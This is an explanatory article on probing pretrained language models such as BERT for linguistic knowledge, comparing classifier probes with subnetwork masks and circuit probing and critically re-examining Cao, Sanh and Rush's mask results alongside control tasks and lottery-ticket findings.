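# Subnetwork probing and circuit probing of pretrained language models

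## Probing a frozen model, and why some researchers replaced the classifier with a mask

Subnetwork probing and circuit probing are two methods for finding out what a language model learned in training. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Although nobody writes grammar rules into it, the trained model makes most verbs agree with their subjects. It may represent something like "subject" or "plural", or it may rely on looser statistics about which words occur together. Both probing methods leave the trained weights unchanged and search the network for a part that does one particular job. They grew out of an older technique, the classifier probe, and a debate between 2018 and 2020 over what that technique measures.

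### Inside a transformer

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers, each containing two blocks. The attention block carries information between tokens through several heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, a small, simple neural network, then processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a researcher can examine one block's contribution apart from the rest.

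The weights are the numbers inside the blocks, arranged in matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every sentence. Activations are the numbers the blocks output for a given sentence. "Neuron" has more than one meaning in this literature, but in the mask studies it usually means one column of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights that produce a single output number.

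### Reading parts of speech from BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, was trained to predict hidden words in ordinary sentences, without part-of-speech labels. To find out where BERT nonetheless separates nouns from verbs, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze the model, keeping all its weights fixed, and trained a small classifier on its activations. For "bark" in "the dogs bark", the classifier receives only BERT's vector for "bark" and should output "verb". They trained the classifier on labelled sentences and tested it on new ones. Because the classifier never sees the neighbouring words, any information it uses about context must come through BERT. Freezing BERT prevents the training from changing its activations to suit the task.

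This is a classifier probe. Tenney and his co-authors ran such probes for eight kinds of label and found part-of-speech information concentrated in lower layers than information about, for example, which pronoun refers to whom. They also reported that 89 percent of the part-of-speech tags were correct at the bottom of the network, where the vectors do not yet carry any context. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, illustrates the difficulty of interpreting such scores by asking whether 87.8 is high. The score depends on the frozen model, the probe and the labelled data, and the number alone does not show how much each contributed.

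### The dispute over probe accuracy

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain that if the activations preserve the sentence in any form, however scrambled, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them. It could learn part-of-speech tagging from scratch, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's learning rather than the model's.

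Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already encountered this problem in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, when they repeated their analysis on a network with random weights as a control. Their networks were LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers have since largely replaced. Probes tagged about 97 percent of words correctly on the best trained language model and 93.8 percent on an untrained network. Always guessing a word's most frequent tag gives 89.9 percent, so most of the probes' accuracy did not depend on training the language model. The gap widened when Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's own training data to 1 percent, with 94.8 percent for the trained model and 74.5 percent for the random one. They proposed that a random network still passes on information about which words are nearby, and that a probe with plenty of examples memorizes which combinations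 of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained model and randomized the labels. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Language modelling shouldn't teach a model these tags, so a probe that predicts them well should be relying on its own capacity to memorize. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a gain of only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task. Shrinking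 the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task, whereas dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not help this probe.

Selectivity could also change conclusions about the model. Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but they were much more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word itself and look up its tag.

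Control tasks also drew objections. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and others pointed out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. Pure memorization is therefore the best way to solve a control task, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that needs context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged the assumption that random labels isolate what the probe itself learns. A probe that steers the model with a learned prompt reached 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. After that result, I find it hard to see control tasks as more than a warning sign, but researchers still use them. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions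 for Direct Answers* adapts them to current models.

To check that its probes weren't just learning where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from, that 2026 study used a control that shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to measure effort along with success. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe that predicts them and then pay only for its mistakes and hesitations:

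total bits = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(correct label | activation)

Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gives it probability 1/2, and three bits if the probe gives it 1/8. If the activations arrange words neatly by part of speech, a simple probe is enough and the total number of bits, including those for the probe itself, is small. Random tags need a bigger probe. On ELMo's bottom layer, the ordinary probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 percent against 93.7), but the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones took 163. In a second version of the measure, the probe isn't sent. The sender and receiver each retrain one as the labels arrive, so a regularity that shows up after few examples saves bits early. This gives Zhang and Bowman's method of cutting the training data a more principled basis.

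The number of bits needed to describe a probe still depends on what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, noted that one can choose that agreement to favour a preferred probe. They preferred to plot accuracy against complexity and keep the probes that no rival beats on both counts, the Pareto frontier. Both measures are needed because the most accurate probe is just a good tagger. With the simplest probe, a bare code for the word's identity works better as input than BERT does, which is an absurd measure of BERT's knowledge of syntax. The task was partly at fault, because looking up each word's tag in a dictionary already gets 86 percent of English tags right. On full dependency parsing, where a probe must find the word that each word depends on, BERT did better than context-free word vectors in four of five languages, all but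 Marathi.

### Taking weights away

All these remedies accept that the probe adds something to the model and then try to correct for it. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) removed weights from the model instead. Theirs was the first study to search BERT in this way for parts that tag words, parse sentences and recognize names. They left the weights frozen and learned a mask of zeros and ones that determines which weights stay and which become zero. The weights that stay form a subnetwork. If it tags words well, they argue, the ability probably came from the weights that BERT already had.

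The argument depends on the claim that choosing a mask teaches the network little. But Cao and colleagues cite work in which a mask alone adapted an image-recognition network to new tasks. They also train a small output layer along with the mask, because BERT has no outputs labelled "noun" and "verb".

Write w for the frozen weights, m for the mask and f for the model. The search then looks for the m that minimizes

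average of L(f(x; w ⊙ m), y) + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here x is a sentence, y the correct labels, and L the task loss, which grows as predictions get worse. The operator ⊙ multiplies each weight by its own zero or one. The sum counts the parts kept, and λ sets the penalty for each. Useless weights can stay in if λ is zero, while a very large λ makes deleting everything the best solution. One entry of m may also control a whole neuron, head or layer. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced circuit probing, which keeps the penalty but changes the loss. The mask covers part of a single block, and the loss is lower when outputs fall into groups according to a hypothesized quantity, such as whether the subject is plural.

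Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, cannot minimize this expression directly because it relies on how the loss changes when a number changes slightly, and each switch can only be 0 or 1. Trying every mask is also impractical, since n switches allow 2ⁿ masks, which is over a billion for 30 weights. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) solved this problem while trying to make networks smaller, in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*. They replaced each switch with a random gate that can take values between 0 and 1, and let training adjust how likely the gate is to open. The penalty becomes the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly. To get exact zeros, they stretched each gate's range slightly past 0 and 1, then clipped values outside those limits to 0 or 1. They trained the weights and gates together, whereas a mask probe uses the same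 kind of gates but keeps the weights fixed.

### Four weights by hand

Suppose a frozen unit computes a weighted sum of four inputs, with weights 2, −2, 1 and 3. The first input is 1 if the subject is plural, the second is 1 if it is singular, and the other two carry something unrelated. The mask (1, 1, 0, 0) leaves the weights 2, −2, 0, 0. Inverting the mask swaps its zeros and ones, which leaves the weights 0, 0, 1, 3.

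| Subject | Other two inputs | All weights | Mask applied | Mask inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| plural | 1, 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| singular | 0, 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| singular | 1, 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The whole unit outputs 2 for one plural sentence and one singular sentence, so the subject's number cannot always be determined from its output, but it can from the subnetwork's. Inverting the mask removes the subnetwork, which is called ablation, and the output then no longer depends on the subject's number. In a real model, the researcher would next measure what the rest of the model can still do.

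The penalty can lead the search to keep only one of two redundant routes. The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) also separates the subjects, with outputs of 2 and 0, and keeps one fewer weight. If a trained output layer can put its threshold at 1, the search will select this mask. But the inverse mask keeps the weight −2, so the unit still responds to number. Ablating the route found by a sparse mask may therefore do little harm even though the model uses the information.

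### Decodable, computable, used

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a probe can decode a property from the activations, whether some subnetwork can compute it, and whether the model uses it in its normal operation.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that how well a probe decodes a property can be a poor guide to how much the model uses it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Coarse parts of speech were decodable with 92.3 percent accuracy, and deleting them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7 percent, so the harm was specific to the part-of-speech directions.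 The beginnings of phrases were also decodable, at 85.1 percent against 59.3 for guessing, yet deleting them left word prediction at 94.2 percent, slightly above where it started. Deleting dependency labels cut word prediction to 7.1 percent, but deleting as many random directions cut it to 12.3 percent, so this drop is much weaker evidence that BERT uses those labels.

A successful mask shows that the frozen weights contain a subnetwork that can compute the property. The full model may still never rely on that subnetwork, because the mask removes whatever would normally override it. Inverting the mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps the rest, gives better evidence that the model uses it, provided that removing random subnetworks of the same size does less damage. Even then, attributing the damage to the loss of one property assumes that the subnetwork did nothing else. Lepori and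 colleagues concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold completely, because single neurons tend to take part in several computations, and they rely on the sparsity penalty to keep the overlap small.

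## Finding parts of BERT that tag, parse and recognize names

Cao and colleagues learned a separate mask for each of their three tasks. They compared the resulting subnetworks with a classifier probe and with fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, and repeated the experiments on copies of BERT with random weights. On the trained model, the mask beat the classifier probe in all three tasks. According to the paper's abstract, the mask also scores lower on random models and is therefore "worse at learning on its own", but the published table shows lower scores in only three of six comparisons.

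### How training sets a switch

The mask uses the random gates of Louizos and colleagues. Training adjusts one number per gate, its location θ, and a higher location makes the gate more likely to be open. Every training step draws a fresh value for each gate as follows:

1. Draw noise U uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β). The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the results crowd towards the two ends of that range.
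3. Stretch S to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2 · S − 0.1.
4. Clamp the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. This is the gate's value Z, which multiplies the weights it controls.

Louizos and colleagues call the resulting distribution the hard concrete. They set β to 2/3, while Cao and colleagues do not state their value. With β at 2/3 and noise of exactly 0.5, for which the logarithm is zero, three locations give these masks:

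| Location θ | Sigmoid S | After stretching | Mask value Z | Chance of a nonzero value over all noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 1.043 | 1 | 0.973 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.832 |
| −2 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 | 0.401 |

Without the stretch, the last gate would let through 4.7 percent of each weight and never remove anything completely. A clamped value does not change when θ moves slightly, so that draw gives gradient descent no information from the task loss, but the noise also produces unclamped draws that do. At location −2, noise above about 0.6 opens the gate at least partly, so training keeps trying the network both with and without those weights. At location 0, noise of 0.9 opens the gate fully and noise of 0.1 closes it.

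The penalty is also computed from the last column of the table, the chance that a gate is nonzero. This chance is σ(θ − β · log(0.1/1.1)), or about σ(θ + 1.6) when β is 2/3. Cao and colleagues average it over all the gates and multiply by the penalty strength λ. If the three gates above were the whole mask, the average would be 0.735. An average of probabilities is at most 1, so the penalty cannot exceed λ, however large the network is.

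The coefficient λ, which scales the penalty, is 0 for the first quarter of training, so the search can look for weights that help with the task before the penalty starts to favor discarding weights. Over the next half, λ rises steadily to its maximum, which is 1 in the main comparison, and it stays there for the last quarter. After training, the method fixes each switch at 0 or 1.

In the main comparison, each switch controls one neuron. By the paper's count, the mask covers 72 matrices with 768 neurons each, for a total of 55,296 switches.

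### Three tasks, two probes and two random copies

The model is bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT that ignores capitalization and has 12 layers and 110 million weights. The tagging and parsing data come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences annotated by linguists, with 12,541 English examples for training and 2,002 for evaluation. The parsing score counts a word as correct only if the system identifies both the word it depends on and the relation between them, such as "subject" for "dogs" in "the dogs bark".

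The name recognition data are 13,862 training and 3,235 test examples from a 2003 competition. The score is F1, which combines the share of the system's marked names that are correct with the share of names in the text that it finds. A system that labelled every word "not a name" would be right about most words but would have an F1 of zero.

Both probes include a trained output layer, or head. For tagging and name recognition, the head is a single linear layer. For parsing, it is a larger component from earlier work by Dozat and Manning that scores pairs of words. In the mask probe, the head receives the output of the masked BERT. The classifier probe leaves BERT intact and inserts an MLP with one hidden layer between BERT and the head. Because the head is trained, part of any score on a random model may come from it.

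*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) later adapted the method to search for the components behind a model's behaviour. It optimized the mask without a trained head, which is possible when the model's own word predictions already express the behaviour. It also replaced the outputs of deleted components with the outputs they produce on an altered input, instead of setting them to zero as before, so the rest of the network still receives realistic values.

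The two probes in Cao and colleagues' experiment differ in their access to the model as well as their capacity to learn. The MLP receives only BERT's final output, whereas the mask can change the computation in every layer. If a late block makes part-of-speech information from earlier layers harder to read, the mask can remove that block's contribution, but the MLP can't. Cao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that access to the entire model partly explains the mask's strength.

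The training settings may also have favoured the mask. Its location parameters had a learning rate of 0.2, while the MLP and the heads had 0.00005, a typical rate for fine-tuning a whole model. The paper reports no search for a better MLP learning rate, so undertraining could explain some of the MLP's deficit.

As controls, Cao and colleagues randomized BERT in two ways. The "reset encoder" copy keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the model uses context, and randomizes the 12 layers above them. The "reset all" copy randomizes the embeddings as well. Cao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of bits needed to describe each probe, but the random copies test more directly what a probe can learn without BERT's training.

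### Accuracy on trained and random weights

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | All reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
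| | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

On pretrained BERT, the subnetworks score higher on every task, with the largest margin in parsing (86.86 against 76.65). They come within about three points of fine-tuning in tagging and parsing and within six in name recognition, which is impressive for a method that cannot change the weights it keeps.

On the two random models, however, the mask scores higher than the MLP in tagging, by 1.00 and 2.37 points. In parsing, it scores 0.22 points higher with the encoder reset and 2.97 lower with everything reset. In name recognition, it scores lower on both models, by 1.26 and 22.42 points. The body of the paper is more careful than the abstract, since it claims "much lower accuracy" on random models only for parsing and name recognition. Of those four comparisons, only the 22.42-point gap fits that description.

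Tagging with the encoder reset is a weak test of any method. Fine-tuning, the mask and the MLP probe all score between 86 and 88 percent, with fine-tuning last, and a dictionary of each word's usual tag does roughly as well. The trained embeddings already identify the word, and there seems to be little more to gain without trained layers. Parsing depends much more on context and separates the methods better. With a random encoder, fine-tuning reaches 79.10, while both probes stay near 54. A mask clearly learns the task much less well than fine-tuning does, but on this evidence it learns about as well as the MLP.

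Subtracting the random model's score from pretrained BERT's score corrects for what a probe and its head can do without BERT's training. The last two columns below show how much of the mask's advantage over the MLP comes from a higher score on pretrained BERT and how much comes from a lower score on the random model.

| Task | Random model | Mask's gap | MLP's gap | From the pretrained score | From the random score |
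|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Encoder reset | 5.86 | 3.72 | +3.14 | −1.00 |
| Tagging | All reset | 21.86 | 21.09 | +3.14 | −2.37 |
| Parsing | Encoder reset | 32.55 | 22.56 | +10.21 | −0.22 |
| Parsing | All reset | 47.02 | 33.84 | +10.21 | +2.97 |
| Names | Encoder reset | 19.85 | 15.45 | +3.14 | +1.26 |
| Names | All reset | 57.11 | 31.55 | +3.14 | +22.42 |

In every row, the gap between pretrained and random BERT is wider for the mask than for the MLP. But in five of the six rows, most or all of that advantage comes from the mask's higher score on pretrained BERT. This supports the claim that masks are good at getting linguistic abilities out of trained weights, but gives much less support to the claim that they learn less by themselves. Comparison with a random model also can't rule out that trained weights just contain more useful pieces. A mask could assemble a parser from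 pieces of BERT that never worked together as one, and the same search would fail on random weights because the pieces aren't there.

The penalty on the mask, rather than its low capacity, may explain the one large difference between the mask and the MLP on a random model. Training penalizes the mask for every neuron it keeps but applies no comparable penalty to the MLP. When a random network contains little that helps to find names, deleting neurons and labelling nearly everything "not a name" may give the lowest loss. The appendix's results for stronger penalties are consistent with this. On the fully reset model, the mask's name recognition score falls from 30.83 to 22.92, 3.41 and 2.04 as the maximum λ rises from 1 to 5, 25 and 125. Cao and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so its effect can't be separated from the mask's own limits.

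Other comparisons also change with the penalty. With λ at 25, the tagging results fully match the abstract's description, since the mask scores 90.66 on pretrained BERT, still above the MLP, and slightly below the MLP on both random models. In parsing, the mask scores 39.84, 43.36, 41.43 and 43.07 on the fully reset model at the four penalty strengths, and two of those scores are above the MLP's 42.81. The scores do not consistently rise or fall as the penalty grows, and the paper does not report the spread over repeated runs, so a three-point difference here is weak evidence.

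Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is more selective than the MLP at every strength except 125. This is nearly right, except that at strength 25 the mask's gap for names with the encoder reset is 14.44, just under the MLP's 15.45. At 125 the penalty removes too much, and the tagging mask does better on the random encoder than on the trained one (86.10 against 84.86).

### Where the subnetworks lie

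A mask also shows which weights the search kept, so Cao and colleagues could count them in each layer. Of the four penalties, they used the largest that kept accuracy within 10 percent of fine-tuning, to keep the masks for this analysis as small as possible. According to their appendix, that penalty was 25 for tagging and parsing and 5 for name recognition. They then measured how much of each layer's attention heads remained.

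In pretrained BERT, the weights that the mask kept were concentrated in particular layers, which were lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for recognizing names. Tenney and colleagues had found the same order with classifier probes. The agreement is informative because the two methods could go wrong in different ways. A classifier measures what is readable at a given layer, including anything computed in lower layers and passed up, whereas the mask has to keep weights that help compute the answer.

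With the encoder reset to random weights, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers for all three tasks. If the search favoured certain layers for reasons unrelated to language, such as how easily gradients reach them, the random model should have shown a pattern similar to pretrained BERT's. The concentration in pretrained BERT therefore very probably comes from its training. Cao and colleagues did not ablate the subnetworks, so this doesn't show that BERT relies on those layers when it predicts words.

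*Derivational Probing* (2025) used linear probes to test whether BERT builds small phrases such as "the concert" before it connects them to the main verb. For each kind of structure, the study averaged the layers at which accuracy improved, weighting each layer by the size of the improvement. If accuracy rose by 30 points at layer 2 and by 10 at layer 6, for instance, the average would be layer 3. The average was lower for small phrases than for the links between the main verb and its dependents, in both the 12-layer and the 24-layer BERT. The study used only single-clause sentences, so it doesn't show how BERT handles clauses inside clauses.

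### Linguistic probing in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of grammar in language models have mostly kept the classifier and limited its capacity by making it linear. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label, so it can separate classes only with a flat boundary. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) used an even simpler version, the mass-mean probe. Its direction is the difference between a model's average activation over grammatical sentences and its average over ungrammatical ones. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its activation, measured from the overall average, points in that direction. The probe is computed without gradient descent, which leaves it very little room to learn the task itself.

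They tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights. The probe's examples came from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and the test was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A probe passed a set if it beat probes with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. Probes passed 13.4 percent of the sets on the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and 94.0 percent on Qwen3-14B.

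Li and Kim tested whether the probe detects improbable sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. They fitted new probes on grammatical sentences to which a model assigned low probability and ungrammatical sentences to which it assigned high probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, which is strong evidence against this possibility.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a trained linear probe on six models of 1 to 9 billion weights. They made their ungrammatical examples automatically, by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary text. The probe was better than the models' own sentence probabilities at judging real grammatical errors, but worse at judging whether a sentence was plausible. It also worked across languages. For Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only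 on English ranked a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for probability. Probes restricted to small random sets of neurons also did fairly well. The signal is so widespread that where any one probe finds it may not mean much.

Other studies have compared what linear probes find with what models do, and the two often don't match. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) probed 32 models for parse trees and tested whether the models whose trees were easiest to recover also did best on BLiMP. None of their three kinds of syntax probe was a statistically significant predictor of performance across the whole benchmark. Two of them predicted how well models match words like "himself" to the right noun. But a control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning, also correlated strongly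 with one grammatical test, so an isolated correlation of this kind proves little.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found the same mismatch within single models. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who will leave, although Mary's name is closer to the verb. On sentences of this type, Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the correct paraphrase 58.3 percent of the time, while a linear probe identified the right person every time. The test has only 48 sentences in three languages, and the probe's score is the best over all layers and several choices of input, so 100 percent is surely an overestimate, but the gap of more than 40 points is still hard to dismiss.

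Further training can also affect probe accuracy and task performance differently. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained linear probes at nine layers to recognize nouns, verbs and adjectives before and after additional training. Probe accuracy rose in the later layers, even in comparison models trained without the study's emphasis on parts of speech. The variant that emphasized verbs improved most consistently on other tasks, but without a corresponding gain in probe accuracy.

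Some researchers still use more flexible probes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and MLP probes and found that the MLP's extra capacity made little difference for grammatical endings in German. Halfway up Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe scored 93.1 percent and the MLP 94.4. The MLP was better at identifying a word's dictionary form in the middle of the network (76.3 against 70.7) but much worse at the last layer (29.2 against 56.9).

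*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used MLP probes, including ones for tagging, dependencies and names, on Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion weights. It tried to divide each model's layers into zones according to what the probes could decode. For Llama-3-70B, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first boundary ran from layer 3 to layer 62, which is most of the network. For Qwen1.5-14B, the same boundary was stable at layer 2. The neat order of tasks in BERT may therefore be a poor guide to where larger models perform the same tasks.

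None of these studies compares a classifier with a mask, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Cao and colleagues' comparison on a larger model. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reuses their mask, but to study how transformers handle new combinations of familiar elements. So the direct evidence that a mask is the better linguistic probe still comes from one model with 110 million weights, released in 2018.

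## Does a mask have less capacity than a classifier?

A probe's capacity is the range of tasks it could learn to perform regardless of what the frozen model has learned. Cao and colleagues argue that a mask has little capacity because it has "many fewer free parameters" than an MLP probe. This is true of the masks in their main comparison, which keep or remove whole neurons, but not of masks over individual weights. Other researchers have used masks over individual weights to make random networks perform almost as well as trained ones.

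### Counting the bits

To compare the probes at equal complexity, Cao and colleagues varied the size of each and counted the bits needed to specify its settings. Each switch in a mask takes one bit. An MLP parameter is a real number, so the number of bits it needs depends on the precision. They therefore plotted a lower bound of 1 bit per parameter and an upper bound of 32.

They varied the size of the mask in nine steps, from one switch per matrix to one switch per weight. For the MLP, they varied the rank r, also in nine steps, from 1 to 768. The MLP reduces BERT's vector of 768 numbers to r numbers and then expands it back to 768. This takes two matrices of 768 by r, or 1,536 · r parameters. In the paper's count, there are 72 masked matrices, six in each layer, and each is 768 by 768.

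| Probe | Switches or parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mask over whole matrices | 72 | 72 |
| Mask over neurons | 72 · 768 = 55,296 | 55,296 |
| Mask over single weights | 72 · 768 · 768 = 42,467,328 | 42.5 million |
| MLP of rank 1 | 1,536 | 1,536 to 49,152 |
| MLP of rank 768 | 1,179,648 | 1.18 to 37.7 million |

On pretrained BERT, the mask was more accurate than the MLP at every level of complexity. The mask tagged and parsed well with only 72 bits, while the MLP's accuracy fell steeply at about 20,000 bits. 72 yes-or-no choices cannot encode the grammar of English, so this is the paper's best evidence that the ability to tag and parse comes from somewhere other than the mask.

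The masks' sizes are easier to judge by how many random labels, like those in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, each could store. Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags, so specifying a random tag for one word takes log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The 72-bit mask could therefore store random tags for at most 17 words, the neuron mask for at most about 13,500, and the weight mask for at most about 10 million. In practice, a search may find a mask that stores far fewer tags, but only the 72-bit mask's limit is low enough to rule out memorization on its own.

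Even at the lower bound of one bit per MLP parameter, the neuron mask needs 21 times fewer bits than the full-rank MLP. The weight mask needs 36 times more bits than that lower bound, and more than the upper bound. As each switch controls fewer weights, the mask begins to need more bits than the MLP, at one bit per parameter, somewhere between 192 and 24 weights per switch. The low-capacity claim therefore depends on how many weights each switch controls, and results for neuron masks don't apply to studies such as *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), which masks single weights.

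### What the count leaves out

Both probes also train an output head, which the count excludes. For tagging, the head has 768 weights and one constant for each of the 17 tags, or 13,073 parameters. Counting each parameter as one bit raises the smallest mask from 72 bits to 13,145 and a 20,000-bit MLP to 33,073. The MLP then has 2.5 times as many bits as the mask instead of almost 280 times as many. The mask still has fewer bits because both probes have the same head, but the original 72 bits are only a small part of what training adjusts.

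The plot also lacks the simplest classifier probe, the head attached directly to unmasked BERT with no MLP in between. For tagging, this is an ordinary linear probe, and it counts as zero bits under this measure. It would be a much better comparison for the 72-bit mask than a low-rank MLP, which discards information. At rank 1, the MLP reduces each word's vector to a single number. The normalization step that follows removes the number's size and leaves little more than its sign, so the head can distinguish only about two kinds of word. The mask can pass all 768 numbers to the head. The MLP's collapse at low complexity is thus largely due to compressing BERT's output, and is weak evidence of how much an MLP can learn.

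Sparse masks also need fewer bits than one per switch. If a fraction p of the n switches is on, an efficient code needs about n · H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

With half the switches on, H is 1 and the code saves no bits. With 10 percent on, H is 0.47, so the neuron mask takes about 26,000 bits and the weight mask 19.9 million. With 1 percent on, the masks take about 4,500 and 3.4 million bits. The penalty on kept parts therefore limits capacity as well as size. But a weight mask needs fewer bits than the full-rank MLP's lower bound only if it keeps fewer than about 0.3 percent of its weights, and one can also compress the MLP.

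### Masks on random networks

Masks can do more than uncover what training put into a network, because they also work on untrained networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues froze small image-recognition networks at their random starting weights and learned the probability of keeping each weight. One network with 266,000 weights recognized handwritten digits with 95.3 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones raised this to 97.8 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the same network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their deepest network reached 76.3 percent with a mask on random weights and 78.3 percent with trained weights.

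These networks had no trained output layer, so all the learning took place in the mask. Two of them also overfitted, meaning they did better on their training examples than on new ones, and Zhou and colleagues had to stop the search early. Overfitting is a typical symptom of high capacity.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got similar results on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave every random weight a score, kept the 30 percent of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and used gradient descent to adjust only the scores. In Wide ResNet-50, with 69 million random weights, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3 percent of the images correctly. ResNet-34, with 21.8 million trained weights, has the same accuracy. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50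 gives 78.1 percent.

On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues got the highest accuracy when the mask kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Accuracy also improved when they took the same number of weights from a wider network. In both cases, accuracy was higher when there were more masks to choose from, as one would expect if choosing a mask is a form of training.

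Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) have since proved, in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, that wide enough random networks almost certainly contain such subnetworks. For any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with 2l layers contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output stays within a chosen error ε of the target's. The proof approximates one target weight at a time. Among many random two-step paths, it keeps one whose weights multiply to nearly the right value and cuts the others. Each trained layer is replaced by two random ones, so the depth doubles.

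In this first proof, the required width grows as a polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the target. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) reduces it to a logarithmic factor by approximating each target weight with a sum of several random values. For example, if the target weight is 0.6, the tolerance is 0.01 and the random values lie uniformly between −1 and 1, a single value has a 1 percent chance of being close enough, so it takes about 100 tries on average. None of the five values 0.83, −0.41, 0.52, −0.24 and 0.37 is close enough on its own, but 0.83 and −0.24 add up to 0.59, which is. Because n values have 2ⁿ subsets, the number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

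The theorems prove that good masks exist but don't guarantee that a search will find them. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best weight mask, but the experiments on images suggest that gradient descent often finds a good one.

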